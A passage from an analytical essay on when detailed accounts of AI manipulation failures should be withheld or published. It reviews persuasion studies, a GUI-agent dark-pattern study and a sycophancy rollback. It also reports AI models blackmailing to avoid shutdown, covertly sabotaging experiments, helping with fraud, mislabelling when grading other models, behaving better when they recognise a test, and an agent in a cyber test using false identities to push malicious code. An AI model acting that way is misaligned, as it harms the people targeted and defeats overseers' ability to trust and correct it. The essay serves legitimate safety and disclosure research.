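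The adversaries also trained for ten rounds, so they were not beginners, and larger models might resist them better. Most importantly, Sinha and colleagues did not compare adversaries that had read an account of a successful manipulation with those that had not. The study therefore offers some evidence about *a* but none about *x*. The team provides an interactive system for exploring the simulated journeys, and in its ethics statement it describes the research as an analysis of weaknesses, not a guide to manipulating users.

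### Debaters who studied a better persuader

The closest thing to a measurement of uplift is a study of AI systems persuading people, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. In the fourth, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

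The AI systems beat every group of humans, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, participants gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI system and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9.

After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI system that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its prompt, and go through their own earlier conversations, with notes on how far each one had changed the other person's mind. They could also see what the AI system would have written at any point in those conversations. This gave them more working detail than most published reports would contain.

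After coaching, the debaters made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinions rose by 1.0 point. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have increased their effect at all. The AI system's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI system's advantage largely to how much information it can supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Reading the AI system's messages doesn't enable a person to type that fast.

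This suggests that a human swindler might gain less from a transcript than people fear. But the debaters averaged nearly nine years' experience, so they may have had little left to learn and may be above the skill range in which published detail helps most. There was also no comparison group of debaters who repeated the task without coaching. Changing a stranger's opinion on policy also differs from getting an agent to break a rule, where one well-chosen sentence might be enough. And the swindler could give the transcript to a language model, which isn't limited by typing speed.

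Participants in the experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Nobody had told them what to look for, so a published warning might help. But if people still can't spot the falsehoods after a warning, they would have to avoid the product to benefit from the warning.

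Hackenburg and colleagues released their data, analysis code, 24 example conversations and the AI systems' exact prompts, but withheld the remaining conversations under a UK AI Security Institute policy. The conversations often contain personal data, and someone could train a more persuasive model on conversations labelled with their effect on opinion. The coaching experiment did not test this second risk, which comes from readers who train models.

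### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have measured how much a published account of social manipulation helps an attacker. An experiment on the refund agent would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly divide volunteers into groups, give each group a different level of detail, and ask everyone to get a refund from a test copy that cannot pay real money. Half of each group could use a language model, which would show whether the detail helps a machine more than a person.

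If transcripts raise the success rate from 5 to 20 percent, the researchers would need about 75 volunteers per group, each making one attempt, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If an outline that names only the kind of pressure raises the rate from 5 to 6 percent, they would need about 8,200 per group. The experiment could therefore show much more easily that transcripts are dangerous than that an outline is safe.

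The value of *x* also depends on how many swindlers read the report and how often they try, so even a precise answer would not give it. A shop could estimate those numbers by comparing its chat logs from before and after publication. It would need to record failed attempts as well as the refunds it pays, because more failed attempts could be an early sign that swindlers have read the report.

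## Can the failure be repaired while the detail is kept back?

Keeping the refund agent's transcripts secret until someone repairs the agent makes sense only if a repair is possible. The repair may require changing a setting, the model's training, or the way language models read text. If the person making the repair needs to know only what kind of pressure worked on the agent, the exact wording can stay private in the meantime.

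### Contingent and fundamental failures

Shapira and colleagues call a failure contingent if better engineering would probably remove it, and fundamental if removing it may take a different design. Their main example of a fundamental weakness is that a language model receives everything, including the owner's instructions, a stranger's e-mail and the contents of a file, as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text). Nothing in that sequence proves who wrote what. The instructions can name the owner, but the model cannot verify that the person typing is the owner. The agents in the study tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or coercive.

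Some failures have a contingent layer and a fundamental one. An engineer can give an agent a private workspace, for example, but the agent may still post private material in public because it doesn't keep track of who can read which channel. Applied to typical manipulation failures, the distinction gives roughly this result:

| Failure | Repair | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys someone posing as its owner | An identity check outside the model | A thief who controls the owner's account passes the check |
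| The agent yields to guilt and deletes its files | Narrower permissions, so that only the owner can delete them | The agent may make other concessions |
| The agent follows rules that an outsider can edit | Narrower permissions, so that only the owner can edit them | Other text can still sway the agent |
| The agent sends private data to a stranger | Human approval before anything is sent | The person approving may miss the problem |
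| The agent deceives or pressures a customer | Retraining, or a return to an older version | The behaviour may survive in situations nobody tested |

An owner can make the repairs in the first three rows without reading a transcript. For example, an owner who knows only that impersonation worked can install an identity check.

But these repairs protect one agent at a time. If the kitchen equipment shop caps its refunds, the transcript becomes nearly useless there and still works on every shop with a looser limit. A researcher who waits for one shop's repair before publishing her transcripts protects only that shop. Shapira and colleagues also warn that making agents more capable without solving the fundamental problems may widen the safety gap.

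### What a human supervisor catches

Human approval seems like a way to catch failures that the other repairs miss. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. They built 16 sites modelled on online shops, social media and video services, and put one manipulative design in each, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a message that shames people who decline.

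Six agents attempted every task. All six resisted shaming, false urgency and misleading claims about what other people had done, but mostly showed no sign of recognising them. No agent explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 designs. Two agents noticed the pre-ticked box and left it ticked.

The researchers then had 22 people do eight of the tasks alone and supervise recordings of OpenAI's Operator, the agent that had performed best, doing the other eight. Participants could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it run, or refuse them by skipping ahead. Supervised runs avoided ten of the designs more often than people working alone did, and two less often. Both avoided the remaining four every time. The paper reports an improvement in 14 tasks, which matches its figures only if the ties count. Each rate comes from about eleven people, so the two declines could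 easily be chance.

Operator had not simply given in to any of the designs when it was tested by itself. It avoided 11 and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five were the designs on which supervised runs did worst:

| Design | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked consent | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
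| Forced disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The agent handed the decision to participants at the right moments, but they often approved anyway. The set-up may exaggerate this, because participants approved by doing nothing and the personal details at stake were fictional. But their attention had also narrowed to whatever the agent was doing. Participants reported noticing no manipulative design 66 percent of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 59 percent when working alone. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

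Tang and colleagues call such uninformed confirmations "blind approvals". They recommend showing the user what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which manipulative features it flagged. Similarly, an employee who approves refunds should see the warehouse's record of the return, not just the agent's summary, because a deceived agent will pass on the swindler's story. Human approval also has to come early enough to prevent harm. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent that had promised under pressure to leave its server stayed once its owner intervened, but it had already deleted entries from its memory.

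### Withdrawing a flattering model

If the fault came with a new version of the model, the developer can go back to the old one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was a chatbot, not an agent with tools, but it had the kind of behavioral flaw that Transluce's policy covers.

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed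 the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were to follow later on 29 April.

OpenAI blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, its standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. It has since promised to add such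 tests and to let behavioural problems block a release.

Supporters of publicity can point out that OpenAI overrode its own testers' doubts, then reversed course within days of the public complaints. It might have overridden a private report too. However, OpenAI was also monitoring the release, so it might have reversed course without the complaints. Secrecy would have achieved little, since ordinary users were encountering the fault without trying to cause it.

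OpenAI could act so quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and had a better version to return to. Neither advantage helps against a weakness that earlier versions share, such as yielding to false authority. The case also shows that a developer can explain a failure in depth without publishing conversations. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer one, which added an account of training and testing, to a good report on a service outage.

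### Repairing one example or the whole class

In 2025, Anthropic published a case study of AI models from several developers in fictional workplace dilemmas. In the best-known scenario, an agent learned that it was about to be shut down and that the person shutting it down was having an affair, and some models used the affair to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*.

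Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic repaired this failure. They concluded that it arose mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. That would make the failure largely avoidable.

They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations, closely resembling the test, in which the model behaved well. The rate of misconduct, averaged over blackmail and two similar tests, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the model's answers in the training conversations also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this material.

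The team got the same reduction with one twenty-eighth as much text by training the model on a different situation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This training also produced the best results on a broader automated audit of the model's conduct. Training on good behaviour in near-copies of the test had not reduced misconduct on held-out audits.

The same problem appeared in a released product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on near-copies, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training material. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training is risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

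If the same holds for the refund agent, its developer should use the researcher's transcripts mainly to test a repair, and write broader training material from her description of the pressure. Withholding the transcripts from the public would then barely delay the repair. The evidence comes from one company's models and concerns misconduct by the models themselves, so it may not apply to agents that outsiders deceive.

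To find out what the developer has repaired, the researcher would test the retrained agent on several sets of conversations:

- **The reported conversations.** If the agent resists only these, the developer has repaired the example.
- **New conversations that use false authority in other words, written by someone else.** If the agent resists these too, the repair covers the kind of pressure she reported. Her own held-out conversations are a weaker test.
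- **Conversations that use guilt, urgency or other pressure to get the same refund.** Success here would suggest a broader repair.
- **Honest customers with valid claims.** An agent that refuses every refund would pass all the other tests.

She also needs enough conversations to rule out a low failure rate. If the agent doesn't fail in 20 conversations, she can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below 14 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 percent, she needs about 300 conversations without a failure.

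### Newer models and a familiar test

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation, according to The Next Web (2026). Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, went looking for other failures in newer models from six developers and found four, all in simulations:

- **Sabotage.** Agents secretly altered an experiment they had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did.
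- **Help with fraud.** Agents tampered with records that could incriminate a company's founder. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.
- **False labels.** Claude models that were grading another model's conduct gave wrong labels to protect behaviour they treated as right.
- **Coaching a leak.** After management had told Claude Opus 4.5 to drop a legitimate safety concern, it gave a frightened employee evidence and helped her word a message to outsiders.

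Opus 4.5 scores zero on the blackmail evaluation, but repairing that failure did not stop it from steering a hesitant person towards a risky act. The researchers do not know how often it does this because they had no reliable automated way to count such cases. They also searched for striking failures and adapted their scenarios to particular models, so the rates for the other failures cannot be used to rank the models.

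The false labels are a problem for anyone who uses a language model to check a repair. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of calls when the prompt said that a correct label would train a refusal out of future models, and in 3.3 percent when the prompt reversed that consequence. An evaluator can reduce this bias by defining the labels strictly and not telling the grading model how they will be used.

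A model can also score well because it recognises the test. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 percent, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising a test. It could have learned to recognise this one from published accounts of the scenario or from the near-copies Anthropic trained it on.

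Publication cannot explain the whole improvement. Sonnet 4 finished pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, before the case study came out, so that text could not have included accounts of the scenario. Its misconduct still fell to about 1 percent in the experiments. The same is true of Haiku 4.5, although Anthropic had also trained that model on near-copies. For models pretrained later, publication remains a possible cause.

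Recognising a test does not always lead to better conduct. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be a test. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs, compared with 4 of the other 8.

To test whether publishing the blackmail scenario changed how models respond to it, a developer could write an equivalent scenario and never release it. If models pretrained after 2025 did better on the published scenario than on the private one, and earlier models did not, publication would be the likely reason. Publication may also affect results on the new scenarios, because Lynch and colleagues have put all their transcripts online, where future models may train on them.

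### When no repair is in sight

No known repair makes a language model reliably resist appeals to guilt, urgency or false authority, and Shapira and colleagues doubt that more engineering around the model will be enough. People can take this as a reason either to publish the detail or to withhold it.

One view is that the researcher should publish if the developer cannot repair the failure, because an embargo that waits for a repair would never end. During the embargo, owners would leave their agents with permissions they would have removed had they known about the failure, and customers would trust promises they would have questioned. Publishing lets both groups protect themselves without the developer's help.

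One could also conclude the opposite, that she should withhold the detail because it stays dangerous. A transcript that exploits a fundamental weakness may work on future agents, and she cannot take it back once it is published. Transluce's exception for models that anyone can download rests on similar reasoning.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because people need the warning to protect themselves, while an attacker gains most from the wording of the attack. They do conflict when the warning reveals the method. For example, a practised liar who learns that an agent gives in to guilt has little need for a transcript to exploit it.

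In that situation, the decision to publish a warning depends on whether the people who hear it can act on it. A shop can cap its refunds, so a warning probably prevents more harm than it causes. If an agent's users can neither restrict it nor stop using it, the warning mostly helps attackers.

A judgment that a weakness has no foreseeable repair can also become outdated. Within 2025, Claude models went from frequent blackmail to a score of zero on the same evaluation, though they may have recognized that they were being tested. A researcher who withholds a transcript because nobody can repair the weakness should therefore try the transcript again on new versions of the agent.

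## Who should decide what is withheld?

Whoever decides what to withhold has to judge whether a fix is coming soon, how much a transcript would help a scammer, and whether people could act on a warning. The company that makes or runs the agent usually has the best evidence on these points, but it often has the most to lose by publishing it. For example, a shop's records may show dozens of false refunds, but customers will learn of them only if the shop or a researcher discloses them.

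*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, concludes that data on real agent failures are scarce. Public incident databases include only harms that have become public, and the researchers expect companies to keep quiet about the rest to protect their reputations. The biggest gap is in subtle, unexpected failures that companies discover internally, which could teach others the most. This is a judgement, and nobody can easily count what companies keep to themselves. The framework's two examples of well-known failures are consistent with it, as both come from users' posts on X. In one, an OpenClaw agent deleted the e-mails of a director at Meta, and in the other, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database.

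### A government institute reports on its own test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reason to keep quiet in July 2026, when agents it was testing targeted real people. AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve a simulated hacking exercise. To see the best they could do, it had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used false identities to press one of the maintainers who review the project's changes to accept the code. No one had instructed the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence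 of real-world harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. In the intervening week, it notified GitHub (which hosts the project), helped remove what the agents had left there, and contacted others who were affected.

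This was coordinated disclosure with an embargo of only a week. That gave AISI and GitHub time to make the only quick repair, which was to remove accounts and instructions that other agents could have reused, as some already had. Retraining a model takes longer than a week, and AISI didn't wait for anyone to do it.

The technical report is 35 pages long, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It includes a timeline of the worst case, extracts from the agent's messages and the exact prompt the agents received. AISI also said how many runs each model had, so readers can calculate each model's rate as well as the overall rate of 8 percent. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent), in 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in none of the 44 runs with the other five models.

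Even so, these rates don't show how often such behaviour would occur in other conditions, and AISI says it cannot yet tell. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

The prompt was the most useful addition. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not shown their prompts when they reported similar incidents. After reading this one, he concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. A commenter on his blog pointed out that the prompt urged the agents to try other methods if the first failed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means.

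The mistake does not fully explain the behavior, since AISI reports that an agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed. But outsiders can debate the cause only because they have the prompt. Publishing it revealed little, since it contained no instruction to deceive anyone.

The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that AISI did not identify the targeted project. A diagram reproduced by Willison (2026) uses placeholders for people and accounts. This was probably to protect people who never agreed to take part in a test. The names would also not help readers understand the failure.

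AISI had less choice about omitting Mythos 5's original reasoning, since an evaluator can't publish what the developer hasn't shown it. AISI saw only summaries written by a smaller Anthropic model. The Record reports that the smaller model once seemed to refuse to continue summarising because the plans involved deception. AISI took this as a sign that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive, but readers can't check that without the original text.

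### How others judged the disclosure

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic objected to the publication in its statement to Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI said that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. Both companies directed attention away from the models and towards the test.

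Independent experts also criticised the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, told the magazine that AISI was right to disclose the incident but should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also faulted the lack of monitoring. Willison recommended reading the whole technical report, though he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the set-up. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the recent incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

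AISI includes much of this criticism in its own account, though an institute concerned only with its reputation would have left it out. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider whether agents should have internet access, and that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

AISI still chose what to investigate and how to describe it. It declined Scientific American's interview requests. The Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately tell The Record whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer crimes. AISI plans an independent review by METR, but the review's scope was still under discussion when AISI published. AISI also searched its older tests for similar behaviour, scanning about 40,000 transcripts according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

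### A developer reports on its own models

Anthropic has published two accounts that can be compared, one about incidents its own models caused and the other about outsiders misusing its models.

| | AISI on its test | Anthropic on its models' incidents | Anthropic on misuse by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | One week after detection | Three incidents reported on 30 July; a fourth at least seven months after it happened | Up to nine months after Anthropic stopped the activity |
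| Detail | Counts, timeline, prompt, extracts | Analysis of causes and the transcript of the worst incident | Selected cases, with attackers' aliases and tools |
| Names | Project and people withheld | Companies attacked not named in the summary | Most victims described only by type |
| Others involved | METR review planned | METR review agreed | Information shared with authorities and industry partners |

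Anthropic reported that its Claude models entered real companies' systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. These incidents were mainly technical break-ins, not manipulation failures, but they show what can go wrong when a developer reports on its own product.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have mistaken their targets for part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) withdrew this explanation because it had relied on the models' stated beliefs. Staff had since rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident with altered evidence. The model kept attacking when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in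 which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing.

Anthropic blames the mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly. That is a fair defence, since an early report with an error may be more useful than a correct one months later. But the error also favoured the company, because customers will forgive a badly configured network more easily than a model that finds excuses to attack. Anthropic has now released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can test the new explanation.

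Outsiders will still lack some of the evidence. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs that the model's statements did not always match its internal state. Outsiders can't examine that activity without the developer's help, so whoever decides what to publish about a failure depends on the developer to explain it.

The way the fourth incident was found is a good argument for involving outsiders. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the incident, which dated from January. Staff came across it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

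METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic also promises a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Fixed criteria would be more useful than another voluntary release, because the company would have to commit to them before knowing how embarrassing the next finding is.

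### When safety and reputation point the same way

The second account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and influence campaigns. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose such misuse. It hopes other developers will recognise the same patterns and governments will get a clearer view of emerging threats.

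The amount of detail varies with the subject. In describing a Russian espionage group, Anthropic names the group's malware and gives an operator's alias, which helps defenders identify the same attackers. It describes most victims only by sector and region. It explains how the group used Claude at almost every stage of its operation, but not how the group got Claude to cooperate.

Anthropic left out what the group told Claude, which is the part that anyone studying manipulation failures would want to see. Leaving it out is probably sensible, because the same approach might work again. But it also conceals how easily Claude's safeguards gave way, which customers and regulators would want to know. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic was protecting the public, itself or both.

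The cases don't show how common such misuse is either, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel examples and says they are not typical. It could publish how many operations it stopped and how long each went unnoticed, which would not help an attacker much.

An outside reviewer who reads the full record, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report, could say whether withholding details made the safeguards look better than they were.

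### Results held back over consent

There are reasons other than misuse to withhold results. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-controlled accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as ordinary users, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. Some replies were tailored to personal details a language model had inferred from a user's earlier posts.

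None of the forum's users had agreed to take part, and the researchers told its moderators only afterwards. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and asked the university to prevent publication. The university at first refused, saying that suppressing the study would be out of proportion to the importance of its findings. After public protests and a legal threat from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish.

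The main objection to publishing these results was that the researchers had deceived people to get them, not that a swindler might use them. That objection would have applied even if the results were harmless. It would have disappeared if every user had consented, but messages shown to change people's minds could still have helped a propagandist.

The two grounds also call for different remedies. Cutting the messages from the paper would have reduced the risk of misuse, and removing names would have protected privacy, but neither would have answered people who objected to being in the experiment at all.

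Withholding the results also had a drawback. A draft already in circulation claimed persuasion rates three to six times the human baseline. That figure spread, but outsiders had no final paper or data to check it against, so the people who had been deceived to produce the finding didn't get a reliable one.

AISI's incident also raises the question of consent, because the maintainers its agent approached had not agreed to take part. But AISI hadn't planned to involve them, and it withheld their names. Its report also warned other maintainers about a danger they might face, whereas the Zurich researchers had created the deception to measure it. A rule against publishing anything learned from people who didn't consent would have suppressed both results and given organisations an excuse to hide accidents.

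### What European rules require

The European Union has settled part of this question beforehand for the most advanced general-purpose models. Their developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. This means strategic persuasion or deception that targets populations or decision-makers and could undermine democratic processes or fundamental rights.

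The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code separates what the authorities receive from what the public receives. The main recipient among the authorities is the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

| Document | Who receives the full version | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report, due when the model goes on the market | The AI Office, with no redactions except those that national security law requires | A summary, where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk |
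| Report of a serious incident | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, with redactions only where other EU law requires them | Nothing required |
| External evaluator's report | The AI Office, as far as confidentiality duties allow | Whatever the evaluator publishes |

A developer may remove from the public summary anything that would weaken its safety measures, along with sensitive commercial information. The developer makes these cuts itself, but the AI Office has the full text and can see what was removed.

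In the full version, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation, plus any record of an agent's actions that matters for understanding a risk. Random choice makes it harder for the developer to show only flattering conversations. But five samples are very few, although the AI Office can ask for more. If an agent manipulated people in 20 percent of its test conversations, five random samples would contain no example of it about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

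The deadlines for reporting a serious incident run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. It normally has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for certain violations of fundamental rights. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output.

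AISI's week was slow compared with these deadlines, but AISI was informing the public, while the EU's first reports go only to authorities. Developers can report faster when a report can be incomplete and stay confidential. A developer can say that it doesn't yet know the cause and correct the report later, without misleading the public as Anthropic did in July.

Many manipulation failures would still escape these rules:

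- **Size.** A false refund of £150 is not a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, a law firm's analysis, also notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting incidents open, which gives developers some leeway.
- **Near misses.** An attack that a maintainer stops in time, as in AISI's test, would probably count as a near miss. That can oblige a developer to update its Model Report but does not by itself require an incident report.
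- **Direction.** The definition of harmful manipulation covers models that manipulate people, so a customer who talks an agent into breaking its rules falls outside it.
- **Who is covered.** The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. A shop that rents a model has none of them.

The rules also require developers to let external evaluators control the publication of their own findings. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories may not retaliate against people who test and publish in good faith and follow certain conditions, such as a responsible disclosure policy. That policy must allow publication within 30 business days unless a heightened systemic risk justifies a longer delay.

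### Weighing the possible deciders

The developer is a poor choice to decide alone, as Anthropic's two accounts illustrate. It can explain a failure better than anyone else, but it also benefits if the explanation is mild. It should be able to correct errors, point out commercial secrets and ask for time to make a repair, but not remove findings because they are unfavourable. SecureBio already makes this distinction. The same limits suit a deployer such as the shop, which has the payment records but would prefer not to publicise that its agent is easy to deceive.

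An evaluator is a better default decision-maker on misuse because it has the transcripts, knows how hard it was to produce the failure and doesn't sell the model. But evaluators also have interests, since they can gain attention from a dramatic finding or may keep their access to the next model by reporting cautiously. A confidentiality agreement can also prevent an evaluator from making the decision at all, as Transluce acknowledges in its policy. In AISI's case, the evaluator had also caused the incident. An evaluator that decides alone should therefore let a second organisation read what it withholds.

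Ethics boards can judge consent and privacy but are badly placed to judge misuse. They review a study before anyone knows what it will find, and they exist to protect participants, not the people a swindler might cheat later. Under American federal rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Their advice can also fail to secure consent. In the Zurich case, the university's ethics committee had told the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its recommendations were not binding.

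A board would be more useful if researchers had to return to it before publication. It could then see the results before deciding whether to leave out real people's conversations. Someone who understands how attackers work would still need to assess the risk of misuse.

By the time a journal editor sees a paper, the researchers have usually chosen what to withhold and may have posted a draft. AISI and Anthropic released their reports on their own websites, so no journal editor was involved. When a journal is involved, its reviewers could read the transcripts in confidence and confirm that the conclusions don't depend on hidden material. This would require at least one reviewer with security expertise and a safe way to share the files.

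Unlike the others, a regulator can demand the full record. It can also compare accounts from several developers and notice when a weakness appears in more than one model. But EU law treats what the AI Office receives as confidential, so the office may know that a public summary is misleading but not be free to publish what is missing. The office also needs enough skilled staff to notice when a summary is misleading. In a statement published with the European Commission's chapter, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

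Governments also have reputations to protect, and they can sometimes use the weaknesses they learn about. A regulator whose own test went wrong, as AISI's did, shouldn't be the only body with the full version.

Splitting the decision among these parties seems safer than giving it all to one. An ethics board can rule on consent, and the developer can ask for a delay with a fixed end. The evaluator can decide which details to withhold to prevent misuse, after a second organisation has read them. A regulator with jurisdiction should receive everything and be able to require a correction if the omissions make the public version misleading. This takes time and requires several parties to handle dangerous material, so it suits a failure in a widely used model better than one in a single shop's chatbot.

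The researcher with the refund agent has fewer outside checks to rely on. No rule obliges the shop to report the false refunds to an AI regulator, and her test conversations involve no real customers whose consent a board could consider. If she withholds the transcripts without showing them to anyone else, she will be the only person outside the shop who knows what her report leaves out. She could ask an institute such as AISI, or a colleague with no stake in the result, to read them before she publishes.
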